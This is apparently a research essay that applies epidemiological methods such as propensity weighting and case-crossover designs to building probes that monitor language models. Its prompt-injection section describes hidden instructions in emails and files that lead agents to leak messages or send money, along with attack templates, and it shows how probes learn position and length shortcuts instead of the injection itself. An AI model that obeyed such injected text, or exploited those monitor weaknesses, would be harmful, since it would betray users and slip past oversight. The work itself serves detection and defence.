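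This approach has its own sources of bias. If the propensity model is wrong, the policy being estimated is wrong too, and the method also requires an outcome model. Choi adds that it is hard to design a real policy that multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by the same number.

### Extrapolation and worst-case bounds

A researcher who needs an answer for the whole population can instead predict the missing outcomes from similar patients. Wang, Tuss and Qi (2019), in *Augmented Weighted Estimators Dealing with Practical Positivity Violation to Causal inferences*, do this to compare new teachers from two training programmes when some schools had hired from only one. For those schools, their method uses a statistical model of all the schools to predict how pupils would have done with teachers from the other programme. The estimate covers every school and is unbiased in large samples if the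 predictions are right.

The danger is that a wrong model can produce a precise-looking answer. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, use a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In their simplest case, with one treated patient at x₁ and one untreated patient at x₂, the variance of the estimated effect for the untreated patient is

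η² [1 − η²/(σ² + η²) · exp(−(x₁ − x₂)²/l²)]

Here η² is the variance of the treatment effect before any data, σ² is the noise in the outcomes, and l sets how far apart two patients can be and still be informative about each other. Far from x₁ the exponential approaches zero, so the variance returns to η² and the estimated effect returns to the model's starting assumption of zero, as if there were no data. Zhu and colleagues intend the method for chance failures of positivity, where the missing patients are probably not far from the observed ones.

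Extrapolation is harder to notice in ordinary linear regression. Suppose the only untreated patients are aged 50 and 60 and a researcher wants a prediction for age 70. A straight line through their outcomes gives the 60-year-old's outcome a weight of 2 and the 50-year-old's a weight of −1. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (Arbour, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) uses negative weights as a measure of extrapolation. Allowing them makes the groups easier to balance, but the answer then depends more on the relationship being linear. The paper's method penalizes negative weights, and a researcher can vary the penalty to see how much a result depends on linearity. The paper includes models that are linear in a language model's last-layer activations, and linear probes have that form.

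*Bounds* avoid choosing a single prediction. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) splits the population in two and assumes the worst about outcomes where overlap fails. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the average effect must be positive when

ψ(c) > Pr(e ≥ 1 − c)

where ψ(c) is the part of the effect that the data identify and c is the cut-off for overlap. The condition is easy to meet if 3% of patients have near-certain treatment. If 95% do, ψ(c) would have to exceed 0.95. Bounds of this type also need known limits on the outcome, as *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) points out.

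Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, narrow the bounds by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. Two patients given the same treatment can have outcomes that differ by at most L times the distance between their characteristics. They increase L until the conclusion no longer holds, then compare that value with how steeply outcomes change with patients' characteristics where overlap is good.

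They tested this on 539 people from a randomised trial of bonuses for finding work, where the true effect was known. They sampled people unevenly to create versions of the data with poor overlap, and chose the trimming limit that gave the shortest confidence interval. As overlap got worse, the interval after trimming covered the true effect less often. Adding the worst-case allowance for the missing region gave a wider interval that covered the true effect.

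### The same methods applied to a probe

No one seems to have published a probe trained with propensity weights. *PRISM* (2026), which studies language models that call tools, comes fairly close. It gives each scenario the same total weight in training, then uses class weights to correct the overall balance of positives and negatives. This stops one scenario from dominating, but it doesn't help with a scenario that has no negatives.

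*Fresh in memory* (2025) comes closer to matching and trimming. Its probes detect whether a model learned something earlier or later in training. To check that the probes weren't relying on simpler statistics, such as the size of the activations, the researchers sorted examples into bins by six statistics and balanced the classes only within bins that contained both. Splitting each statistic into N ranges gives N⁶ bins, or 15,625 when N is five. As the bins get finer, more of them contain only one class and are dropped.

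*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tests inverse weighting on language-model data, though not for a probe. It examines how far a measure of faithful reasoning shifts when researchers include only the problems that a model solved. The rate was 0.507 on all problems and about 0.58 on the solved ones. Weighting each solved problem by the inverse of its probability of being solved gave 0.564, which removed only 23% of the gap. The largest weight was 3.83, so extreme weights do not explain why the correction was so small. The propensity model used only the number of steps in a problem, and solved problems presumably differed in other ways too.

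The mapping from patients to probes is therefore a derivation here, not an established method. The behaviour takes the place of the treatment, the kind of prompt takes the place of the patient's characteristics, and the activations are the outcome. A weighted version of the difference-of-means probe is

θ = Σ s(z) (μ⁺(z) − μ⁻(z)), with s(z) proportional to h(z)·p(z)

where p(z) is the share of traffic that kind z makes up, and μ⁺(z) and μ⁻(z) are the average activations of its positives and negatives. Since each subtraction is within one kind of prompt, whatever the prompts of that kind have in common cancels. For logistic regression, the same weights multiply each example's penalty.

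Suppose a model receives three kinds of prompt. *Mixed* prompts make up 5% of traffic, and the behaviour occurs half the time. *Near-certain* prompts make up 45%, and it occurs 98% of the time. *Certain* prompts make up the remaining 50%, and it always occurs. The overall rate is 96.6%. In 10,000 transcripts there are 340 negatives, with 250 from mixed prompts, 90 from near-certain prompts and none from certain prompts.

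A detector could do well on these transcripts without detecting the behaviour. If it scores mixed prompts 0, near-certain prompts 0.5 and certain prompts 1, its AUROC is 0.92. Class weighting would not expose this, because it gives all 340 negatives the same weight, so mixed prompts would still supply 74% of the weighted negatives and 3% of the weighted positives. Applying overlap weights to the test set would give both classes the same mixture of prompts, and the detector's AUROC would fall to 0.5.

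The weights differ in which negatives they rely on:

| Method | Weight per negative: mixed, near-certain | Mixture described: mixed, near-certain, certain | Effective number of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse weighting, without certain prompts | 2, 50 | 10%, 90%, 0% | 111 |
| Trimming to 0.1–0.9 | 2, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 250 |
| Overlap weights | 0.5, 0.98 | 59%, 41%, 0% | 305 |
| Positives weighted to match the negatives | 1, 1 | 74%, 26%, 0% | 340 |

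Some prompts always produce the behaviour, so they have no negatives, and the inverse weight on a negative would be 1/0, which is undefined. Their positives have a weight of 1, but the researchers still have to drop them because they would make up half of the weighted positives and none of the weighted negatives.

Truncation causes a milder version of the same problem. With propensities capped at 0.9, near-certain negatives get a weight of 10, and the effective number of negatives rises to 196. But mixed prompts then make up 36% of the weighted negatives and only 9% of the weighted positives, so θ partly reflects the difference between the two kinds of prompt. For a probe, overlap weights look like the better default because they keep the two kinds balanced and the effective number of negatives close to 340.

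Every row of the table has 0% for prompts on which the behaviour is certain to occur. Trimming keeps 5% of traffic, and even overlap weights exclude half of it. The choice of weights determines which prompts the probe's accuracy refers to, but no choice adds information about prompts on which the behaviour always occurs.

Multiplying the odds of the behaviour by a factor δ is one way to model a partial fix. At δ = 0.1, the propensity of mixed prompts falls from 0.50 to 0.09 and that of near-certain prompts from 0.98 to 0.83, while certain prompts stay at 1.00. The overall rate falls only to 88%. The negatives would go from 74% mixed to 37% mixed and 63% near-certain, so a developer could reweight the existing negatives to estimate how the detector would perform after such a fix. A fix that worked on prompts where the behaviour is certain would produce negatives that reweighting can't reproduce.

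For those prompts, the only options are to extrapolate or to state a bound. A linear probe extrapolates automatically, because it applies the direction it learned on the other prompts. Checkervarty's results suggest that this can work for some concepts but works badly for others. Leaving out one kind of conversation reduced a probe's gain by 5% for high-stakes situations but by about half for instruction following. A developer could run a similar check by training on mixed prompts and testing on prompts where the behaviour almost always occurs, though success there would not guarantee success on prompts where it always occurs.

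Activations have no natural limits, but a false-alarm rate lies between 0 and 1, so worst-case bounds apply to it directly. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5 of the 250 mixed negatives (2%) and 3 of the 90 near-certain ones (3.3%). If a complete fix removed the behaviour from all traffic, and these two kinds of negatives still looked as they do now, they would add 1.6 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate. Prompts where the behaviour is now certain could add anything from 0 to 50 points, so the overall rate would be between 1.6% and 51.6%.

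That range is too wide to be useful, but the reasoning of Ma and colleagues turns it into a better question. For the overall rate to stay below 5%, the rate on certain prompts must stay below 6.8%, about twice the rate on near-certain prompts. A developer can at least argue about whether that is likely. (The 3.3% rests on three false alarms, so the true margin could be considerably smaller.)

### Running the model again

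Much of the weighting is unnecessary because a developer, unlike a doctor, can run the same case again. About 1,000 runs of mixed prompts and 25,000 runs of near-certain prompts would give 500 negatives from each kind of prompt. With 500 positives from each kind as well, every example could have a weight of 1. The developer also chooses the mixture of prompts to train on, whereas an epidemiologist usually has to accept the patients who turned up.

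A developer can also measure a prompt's propensity directly by running it repeatedly, without a model based on other prompts. This still takes many runs when the behaviour is common. If 6 of 300 runs are exceptions, the estimated propensity is 0.98 and each exception gets an inverse weight of 50. By chance there might have been 4 exceptions or 9, which would give weights of 75 or 33. If the developer runs each prompt only once, every prompt appears to have a propensity of 0 or 1. The developer then has to group prompts by kind, and if the groups are too broad, the detector can learn differences between prompts within a group.

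Comparing runs of the same prompt removes those differences, which medicine can only approximate by comparing a patient with himself at different times. But a probe can then tell runs apart only by using activations from the response. Before the model writes its first token, its activations depend only on the prompt, so they are the same whether or not the run goes on to show the behaviour. A probe that uses only these activations can at best learn the propensity.

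The analogy is also imperfect on cause and effect. A treatment comes before its outcome, but many of the activations a probe reads come before the behaviour and may help to cause it. The weighted difference therefore shows how activations differ between runs with and without the behaviour on comparable prompts, rather than the behaviour's effect on them. This is enough for detection.

For some prompts, a developer can get a negative example only by changing the prompt or the model, and that example may then differ from the positives in more than the behaviour.

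## Patients who serve as their own controls

Weighting can't supply a comparison group when everyone in the population is exposed. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) argued that a cause is hardest to identify when it is present everywhere. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, comparing patients with healthy people would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking could not explain why some people got it and others didn't.

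Rose's remedy was to compare populations, or the same population at different times. In Scotland, where everyone's water is soft, soft water had no visible relation to local death rates from cardiovascular disease. Across the UK, where water hardness varies much more, its correlation with these death rates was −0.67.

Pellagra, a disease of vitamin B3 deficiency, illustrates both kinds of comparison. It broke out in the southern United States in 1906 among poor people whose diet of cornmeal, molasses and salt pork had apparently been the same for generations. Frank (2022), in *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease*, describes the likely cause, a milling machine patented in 1900–1901 that removed the vitamin-rich germ of the corn. The dates fit this explanation, as does the fact that mill towns that depended on the company store suffered much more than nearby country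 people who still ground their corn with stones.

Such comparisons are limited because populations differ in many ways at once. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot adds the ecological fallacy: a country with more smokers may have more lung cancer even if the smokers aren't the ones who get it. The equivalent for language models is comparing whole models, which researchers have tried for reward hacking.

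### Comparing two windows in the same person

Even if everyone is exposed to something, they may not be exposed all the time. Almost everyone may get a vaccine during a campaign, for example, but each person is unvaccinated until the day they get it. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes designs that compare exposed and unexposed periods in the same person, and so need no unexposed group.

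The case-crossover design, which Maclure introduced in 1991, includes only people who had the event. It compares their exposure just before the event with their exposure in one or more earlier windows. Mittleman and colleagues used it to study whether vigorous exercise triggers heart attacks. Shahn, Hernán and Robins (2022), in *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design*, explain a simplified version, which compares the hour before the heart attack with the same hour a day earlier. For 200 invented patients, the result might look like this:

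| | Exercised in the same hour the day before | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Exercised in the hour before the heart attack | 6 | 48 |
| Did not | 12 | 134 |

Only patients whose two windows differ count, and the odds ratio is 48/12 = 4. Mittleman and colleagues' actual estimate was 5.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 7.7. Genes, sex and anything else that stays the same over the two days can't make exercise more common in one window than in the other. With several earlier windows, the Mantel-Haenszel method counts pairs of windows, so a patient who exercised before the heart attack and in three of ten earlier windows adds seven to the numerator.

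The design still requires positivity, but within patients rather than between them. If every patient had exercised in both windows, the odds ratio would be 0/0.

The self-controlled case series, which Farrington proposed in 1995 for vaccine safety, compares the rate of events in a risk window after the exposure with the rate during the rest of the observation period. If 20 events fall in a 40-day risk window and 80 in the other 320 days, the rate ratio is (20/40) / (80/320) = 2. Since observation continues after the event, the event must not change later exposure. A blood clot that makes someone postpone a vaccination can break this rule.

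Maclure and Mittleman (2000) concluded in *Should We Use a Case-Crossover Design?* that the case-crossover design works best when exposure is intermittent, its effect is immediate and brief, and the event is abrupt. If exposure is continuous, it differs between windows for few people. If the event develops slowly, researchers cannot tell where to put the window before it. Exposure in the earlier window may also still have an effect in the later one, a problem called carry-over, so researchers often leave a gap between the windows. One study of antibiotics and damage to the aorta compared the 60 days before hospital admission with days 90 to 150 before it.

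Exposure must also have no time trend. If a drug is becoming more popular, patients are more likely to be taking it in the later window whether or not it causes the event.

Published studies often break these rules. Nordmann, Biard and colleagues (2012), in *Case-Only Designs in Pharmacoepidemiology*, found that only 12 of 50 case-crossover studies met all the assumptions. In a later review with somewhat different criteria, Gault, Castañeda-Sanabria and colleagues (2017), in *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases*, judged that 35 of 53 met the major ones. The most common failure was studying a drug that people take continuously.

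### Long exposures and time trends

Kubota and Kelly (2023), in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, simulated how continuous use of a drug biases the estimate of its effect. Patients took the drug every day for 60, 120 or 180 days, with 60 drug-free days before and after, and the drug multiplied the risk of the event by 4.0 on the days they took it. With a single control day, 60 days before the event, the estimate was about 4.0. With all 60 preceding days as controls, standard conditional logistic regression gave 7.8.

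The reason is that the regression treats every ordering of a patient's days as equally likely. For a patient with k exposed days out of 61, it assumes that a harmless drug would be in use on the last day with probability k/61. But these patients took the drug in one unbroken block. The 61 days contain either the start of the block, with the last day exposed, or its end, with the last day unexposed. In this simulation the two are equally likely, so the true probability is 1/2 for every k. With a rate ratio of 4, the last day is exposed in 80% of the informative cases, and the regression looks for the β that satisfies

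average over k of kβ / (kβ + 61 − k) = 0.8

The solution is about 7.4, close to the simulated figure.

Kubota, Kelly and colleagues had already proposed a correction in *A novel weighting method to remove bias from within-subject exposure dependency* (2021). They give a patient's exposed days one fixed total weight and the unexposed days another, however many there are of each, and estimate the ratio of the two weights from the cases. This removed the bias, as did the Mantel-Haenszel method.

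Neither correction helped when 30% of the simulated patients switched to a different drug and left the study, so that fewer people remained to have events after treatment. The estimate was then 5.9 even with one control day, and 12.7 with 60. The case-time-control design addresses this problem by calculating the same odds ratio in people without the event and dividing the original odds ratio by it. If 18 healthy people exercised only in the later hour and 12 only in the earlier one, their odds ratio would be 18/12 = 1.5, and the invented odds ratio of 4 would fall to 2.7. In the simulation with 60 control days, Kubota and Kelly had to combine this design with one of the other corrections to get back to 4.0.

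The case-time-control design assumes that the trend is the same in both groups. Bots and colleagues point out that this assumption may fail if people who are about to have the event are sicker and already taking more medicine.

Some biases have no such standard correction. In one simulation by Shahn and colleagues, a hidden cause such as a blood clot raised the risk of the event for two consecutive hours, and the design gave an estimate of 2.8 when the true ratio was 2. When they shortened the exposure's effect from an hour to a second, the estimate was 1.84. They consider the design better for testing whether there is any effect than for measuring its size.

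### Onset within a transcript

A behaviour that occurs in every transcript may still begin at a particular token. The tokens before this onset can then serve as negatives. For N transcripts, a self-controlled version of the difference-of-means probe would be

θ = (1/N) Σ (āᵢ,after − āᵢ,before)

where āᵢ,after and āᵢ,before are the average activations in a window after and a window before the onset in transcript i. Whatever the system prompt or the topic adds equally to both windows cancels. With a behaviour rate of 98%, 10,000 transcripts could supply up to 9,800 such pairs, even if none of the 200 exceptions were usable.

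The assumptions apply here too. The onset must be abrupt enough for someone to mark it, which is possible for an invented citation but hardly for an answer that misleads by leaving something out. Carry-over affects only later tokens, because in the usual kind of language model a token's activations don't depend on the tokens after it. The activations before the first onset therefore contain no trace of the behaviour itself, but those after an episode may.

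The time trend is a more serious problem. If the behaviour continues once it has begun, every negative comes earlier in its transcript than the matching positive, and a probe can separate them by position alone. The next section describes a monitor of AI agents that learned position in the conversation. Bots and colleagues warn that confounding by time is especially likely when all the windows of one kind come first. Behaviours that come and go, such as inventing names, also provide negatives after an episode, but these risk carry-over from the episode.

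A variant of medicine's case-time-control design uses future cases as the controls, so it would work even if the behaviour occurred in every transcript. Suppose the behaviour begins at token 400 in one transcript and at token 900 in another. Between tokens 300 and 500, activations in the first transcript change because of both the behaviour and the position, but in the second only because of the position. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves the change due to the behaviour, provided that onsets vary and that position affects both transcripts in the same way.

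### Detection and early warning

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes anticipate the onset of repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Loops occurred in only 3.2% to 8.6% of the main test responses, so loop-free responses were plentiful. Another language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked the test set. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it raised an alarm on at most 5% of loop-free validation responses, then recorded whether the first alarm in each looping response came before the onset.

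| Model | AUROC for whole responses | First alarm before onset | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probe's AUROC is nearly perfect for all three models, but on Mistral it usually detects a loop only after the loop has started. AUROC doesn't measure timing, because it uses only the highest score in each response, wherever that occurs. A rule that flags the last token of any response that reaches the length limit also has an AUROC of 0.999 or more, even though its flag always comes too late to serve as a warning.

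De Negri and colleagues cite a medical parallel. A widely used sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 on those made before doctors began to act on a suspicion of it.

Early warning is harder to measure when the behaviour is nearly universal, because setting a false-alarm limit requires healthy transcripts. Without a limit, a detector could seem to give early warning every time by flagging the first token of every transcript. A developer can still check whether alarms become more frequent as the onset approaches. Alarms did become more frequent on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral their frequency stayed level until the loop began.

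### A disposition present from the first token

The self-controlled comparison fails in a different way if the model is disposed to the behaviour from the start. Suppose one number in the activations records the disposition and another records the behaviour. A healthy transcript has (0, 0), a token before the onset has (1, 0), and a token after it has (1, 1). Subtracting "before" from "after" gives the direction (0, 1), which scores a token before the onset at 0, the same as a healthy one. Subtracting healthy tokens from "after" instead gives (1, 1), which scores the same token at 1. A self-controlled probe can therefore detect the behaviour once it has begun but not the disposition, for the same reason that Rose's researchers would overlook smoking.

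The loop study contains some evidence of this effect. On Apertus, the share of first alarms that came before the onset rose from 54% to 66% when the training labels counted the last 256 tokens before the onset as positives instead of negatives. In that better version, nearly all the negatives came from healthy responses, which a developer lacks when the behaviour is nearly universal.

Moving the boundary by 256 tokens also doesn't help if the tendency to loop is present from the first token. The researchers trained other probes together with small adjustments to the model's layers. In Apertus's looping responses, even over 1,000 tokens before the looping began, these probes flagged a larger share of tokens than at any of the first 2,048 positions in healthy responses. This suggests that the activations can show very early that a response will go wrong. On Llama, the share was just as high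 in long healthy responses, so the probes may have been responding partly to length.

A developer without healthy transcripts could test whether activations in the first 100 tokens predict how soon the behaviour begins. This test might reveal a disposition whose strength varies between transcripts, but not one that is equally strong in all of them.

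## Prompt injection: negatives taken from the same run and negatives built to match

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in content, such as an email or web page, that an AI agent will process during a task for a user. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox and the attack succeeds, the agent forwards the messages to the attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports injections on thousands of real web pages, most of them generated from a small number of recurring templates.

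A probe can screen each tool output (the email, file or web page that a tool returns to an agent) before the agent acts on it. This adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Whatever the probe flags goes to a slower check, such as a second language model that reads the conversation. Anthropic runs such probes in many of its products. In coding tests with a strong automated attacker, they cut the share of successful attempts from 91% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but only from 19% to 16% for Claude Sonnet 5, both with reasoning switched on.

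### Attacked runs as their own controls

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on agents in *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel-booking site. Whenever the agent was about to act, they labelled that moment positive if it came directly after a tool output containing an injection, and negative otherwise. On eight models, the best probes had AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.98 when tested on applications, attack templates and system prompts not seen in training.

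Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined what such scores mean. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models and first trained probes in the usual way, on attacked runs only. Only between a fifth and a third of the moments in those runs are positive, so negatives are plentiful. The negatives come from the same attacked runs, either before the injection arrived or later, when the agent was reading an ordinary tool output. Each run therefore serves as its own control, like a patient in a case-crossover study.

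The user's request and the system prompt stay the same throughout a run, so they can't distinguish its positives from its negatives. But the conversation gets longer, and injections arrive at fairly predictable points in it. Kale and Vishwanath measured how much this gives away by fitting a logistic regression to seven numbers that require no access to the model's activations:

- the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output
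- the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs together

This baseline had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes. The four position features alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. The length features added the rest, because an injection usually makes a tool output longer.

This is the time-trend bias of self-controlled designs, in an extreme form. At the first moment of a run, the agent has read only the user's request, so that moment can never be positive. In the language of epidemiology, positivity fails structurally there. If a share f of the negatives were first moments, a detector that only checked whether the latest message was a tool output would have an AUROC of

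f × 1 + (1 − f) × ½

With f at one third, that is 0.67, before the detector has used anything else about the conversation.

Testing on new applications doesn't expose a probe's reliance on position and length, because those shortcuts also work there, as the baseline's scores show. Dong and colleagues treated the gap between a probe's AUROC on its training data and on unfamiliar data as a sign of how much it relied on shortcuts, and this gap narrowed as they added training examples. But the gap can only reveal shortcuts that don't carry over to the unfamiliar data.

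### Comparisons at the same moment

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had already found similar shortcuts in an agent that browses the web from screenshots. Their probe distinguished screenshots containing a malicious banner from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the words on the banner with gibberish, keeping its position, font, colour and number of characters. The probe distinguished the gibberish banners from ordinary screenshots equally well (0.998), but could not rank the malicious banners above the gibberish ones (0.489). It did somewhat better against banners with harmless instructions (0.718), so it may have learned something about meaning. With only 20 test runs, the 95% interval for the comparison between malicious and gibberish banners ran from 0.33 to 0.65.

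Li and colleagues also tested injections in text, where a baseline of four numbers reached an AUROC of exactly 1. This was inevitable because one of the numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which was zero for every negative and above zero for every positive. Kale and Vishwanath's baseline is a fairer test, since its seven numbers can be computed from the conversation alone.

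They built their matched cases from one AgentDojo template, a block marked as important information, addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker has added such a block to the file that contains it. The real attack and its variants all occur at the same moment of the same task:

| Case | What the file contains besides the bill | Label | Shortcut it removes |
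|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The block, with a request to send money to the attacker | positive | |
| Clean twin | Nothing | negative | position in the conversation |
| Harmless look-alike | The block, with a notice that a meeting has moved | negative | formatting as a sign of attack |
| Plain-text attack | The attacker's request without the block | positive | missing formatting as a sign of safety |

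In a fifth case, used only for testing, the file contains a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Real emails often contain such instructions, so a monitor that flagged them all would be of little use.

The AUROC of the conversation baseline fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins. It stayed above 0.5, presumably because the twins are still shorter than the attacks. Against look-alikes, which add text of similar length, it was 0.59 to 0.65.

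The standard probes still ranked most attacks above their twins, so they had learned something about the injection. But at the 0.5 probability threshold Kale and Vishwanath used, the probes also flagged most of the twins and nearly all the look-alikes.

### Results of training on matched cases

Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins, look-alikes, plain-text attacks and all the other moments from clean runs to the training data. They also switched to a logistic regression that penalises large weights. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained the same regression on the standard data. The table gives medians over the six models, and all percentages use the 0.5 threshold.

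| Applications | Probe | AUROC, attacks against twins | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| | Logistic regression, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| | Logistic regression, matched data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| New | Standard probe | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
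| | Logistic regression, standard data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| | Logistic regression, matched data | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In seen applications, the change of classifier accounts for about a third of the drop in false alarms on twins, from 80% to 59%, and the new data for the rest. For look-alikes, nearly all the improvement comes from the data. On Qwen3.5-9B, with the threshold set to flag 5% of twins, the standard probe caught only 7% of attacks, while the probe with matched data caught 96%. Both had an AUROC of 0.99 or more in the standard evaluation.

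Kale and Vishwanath added fewer than 2,000 new negatives to each model's standard training data, which already contained between 12,457 and 18,588. The twins came from only 111 to 139 distinct moments, because one clean moment is the twin of every attack on the same user task at that point. This fits Checkervarty's finding that covering the right kinds of case matters more than the number of examples.

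They also added each ingredient separately, using the same classifier at the same layer. These are the median false alarms in seen applications:

| Added to the standard data | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean moments from other positions, as many as the twins | 45% | 94% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% |
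| Twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |
| Everything | 17% | 11% |

Clean data helps most when it comes from the same moments as the attacks. Training on twins does little to stop the detector from flagging look-alikes, and training on look-alikes still leaves more than a third of the twins flagged, so a developer needs both. The plain-text attacks made little difference.

Even the correction for formatting is partly specific to one template. Other AgentDojo attacks begin with "TODO:" or a fake system-message marker. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices behind those prefixes, the probe trained on matched data flagged 49% of them in seen applications, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on standard data. The matched probe had flagged only 11% of look-alikes in the template it was trained on. Removing one shortcut this way may therefore leave a similar one in place.

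### What a monitor gains

The 0.5 threshold makes the standard probe look worse than it would be in careful use. Kale and Vishwanath calculated how many second checks each probe would cause per million tool outputs if 1% of the outputs carried an attack. At 0.5, in seen applications, the standard probe would cause 315,000 checks and the probe with matched data 74,000. Since 10,000 of the outputs carry attacks, at most about 3% of the standard probe's alarms and 14% of the matched-data probe's could be correct.

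Most of the difference in the number of checks disappears at a stricter threshold. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, both probes triggered about 20,000 checks, but the standard probe caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the probe with matched data caught 95%. The logistic regression on standard data caught 91%, but triggered 45,000 checks. These percentages are based on 48 to 163 successful attacks per model, and the matched-data probe's advantage over the standard probe was statistically clear for only three of the six models.

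In new applications, the probe with matched data flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the 0.5 threshold, against 95% for the standard probe. This was partly because the probe with matched data scored everything lower in new applications, so the 0.5 threshold was too high. It still ranked plain-text attacks above their twins better than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. But choosing a new threshold did not reliably fix the low detection rate. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of the new application's normal outputs, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe with matched data caught 74%. Training on three applications instead of two didn't help either.

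Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text classifier on counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output, using the same matched data. In seen applications, it had an AUROC of 0.99 against twins and flagged only 4% of look-alikes, so on these attacks it did at least as well as the probe without using any activations. Some of the performance of both detectors may come from AgentDojo's reuse of one attacker account in each application. The probe was better at catching plain-text attacks. It also did better in new applications when the threshold came from the training applications, catching 82% of successful attacks while the text classifier caught 38%.

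### Removing a text and removing a disposition

Clean twins make good negatives because removing the injection changes almost nothing else. Kale and Vishwanath checked this on four of the models by inserting the injections into clean runs, where the attacker would have put them, and replaying the agent's own tool calls. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the result matched the prompt from the attacked run token for token. In the remaining pairs, the agent had presumably taken different steps before it reached the injection. Rewriting a text with a language model is much less exact, because the model may change other things too.

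An injection is a piece of text that a developer who controls the agent's input can leave out. So even if every run is attacked, each positive can be paired with a negative that has the same input without the injection. But if a model flatters every user, removing words from the prompt won't necessarily stop it, because the disposition is in the weights, which affect every token. Retraining the model or telling it to behave differently may remove the flattery, but either can also change other activations.

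The labels also mark whether injected text is present, not whether the agent obeyed it. In runs with the formatted block, the agents carried out the attacker's task only 9% to 30% of the time, depending on the model. A detector that recognised injected text perfectly would therefore be wrong on 70% to 91% of these attacks if it were used to detect obedience. An agent can also obey an injection even when the internal signs of it are strong. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until they fooled Qwen3-8B, and their probe still detected the injected text with an AUROC of 0.999.

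The scores may still carry some information about obedience. Kale and Vishwanath found that, in new applications, Qwen3.5-9B had obeyed 49% of the attacks their probe caught and 8% of those it missed. The difference was in the same direction for three other models, but small or absent for the remaining two.

Suppose an agent obeyed 98% of injections and a developer wanted to detect obedience. Clean twins would supply as many negatives as positives, but none would contain an injection for the agent to obey. A probe could separate them perfectly from the positives by detecting injected text, yet do no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) at distinguishing attacks the agent obeyed from those it ignored. To learn that difference, the probe would need examples from the 2% of attacks in which the agent read the injection and carried on with the user's task.

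## Reward-model preferences: rewriting a text twice to cancel the rewriter's errors

A developer can delete an injection from a file without changing the rest, but politeness, flattery and length are harder to remove because they are properties of the whole text. Researchers have studied this problem closely for reward models, which score the quality of an answer to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models, so a reward model that gives long answers higher scores will probably produce a long-winded language model.

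The simplest way to measure a reward model's preference for long answers is to subtract the average score of short answers from that of long ones. But long answers may also be better informed or more carefully written, which would affect the difference. Ideally, each long answer would be compared with a shorter version that is otherwise identical, but the data contain no such version, because shortening a text also changes its wording.

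### Apparent and real violations of overlap

The usual remedy is to adjust for everything else about the text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain why this seems impossible. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether polite emails get faster replies. Adjusting for the whole email would account for its topic and the writer's skill, but the text also determines whether the email is polite. The propensity is therefore 0 or 1 for every email, which violates positivity.

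Gui and Veitch call this violation apparent because the researcher doesn't need to adjust for the polite wording itself. Let C be the rest of the email, meaning its topic and any content that depends on both topic and politeness. If C doesn't determine whether the email is polite, then 0 < Pr(A = 1 | C) < 1 and overlap holds. The violation is real if C does determine this, as it would for emails to judges if everyone wrote to judges politely.

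The effect they define is

E[ E(Y | C, do(A = 1)) − E(Y | C, do(A = 0)) ]

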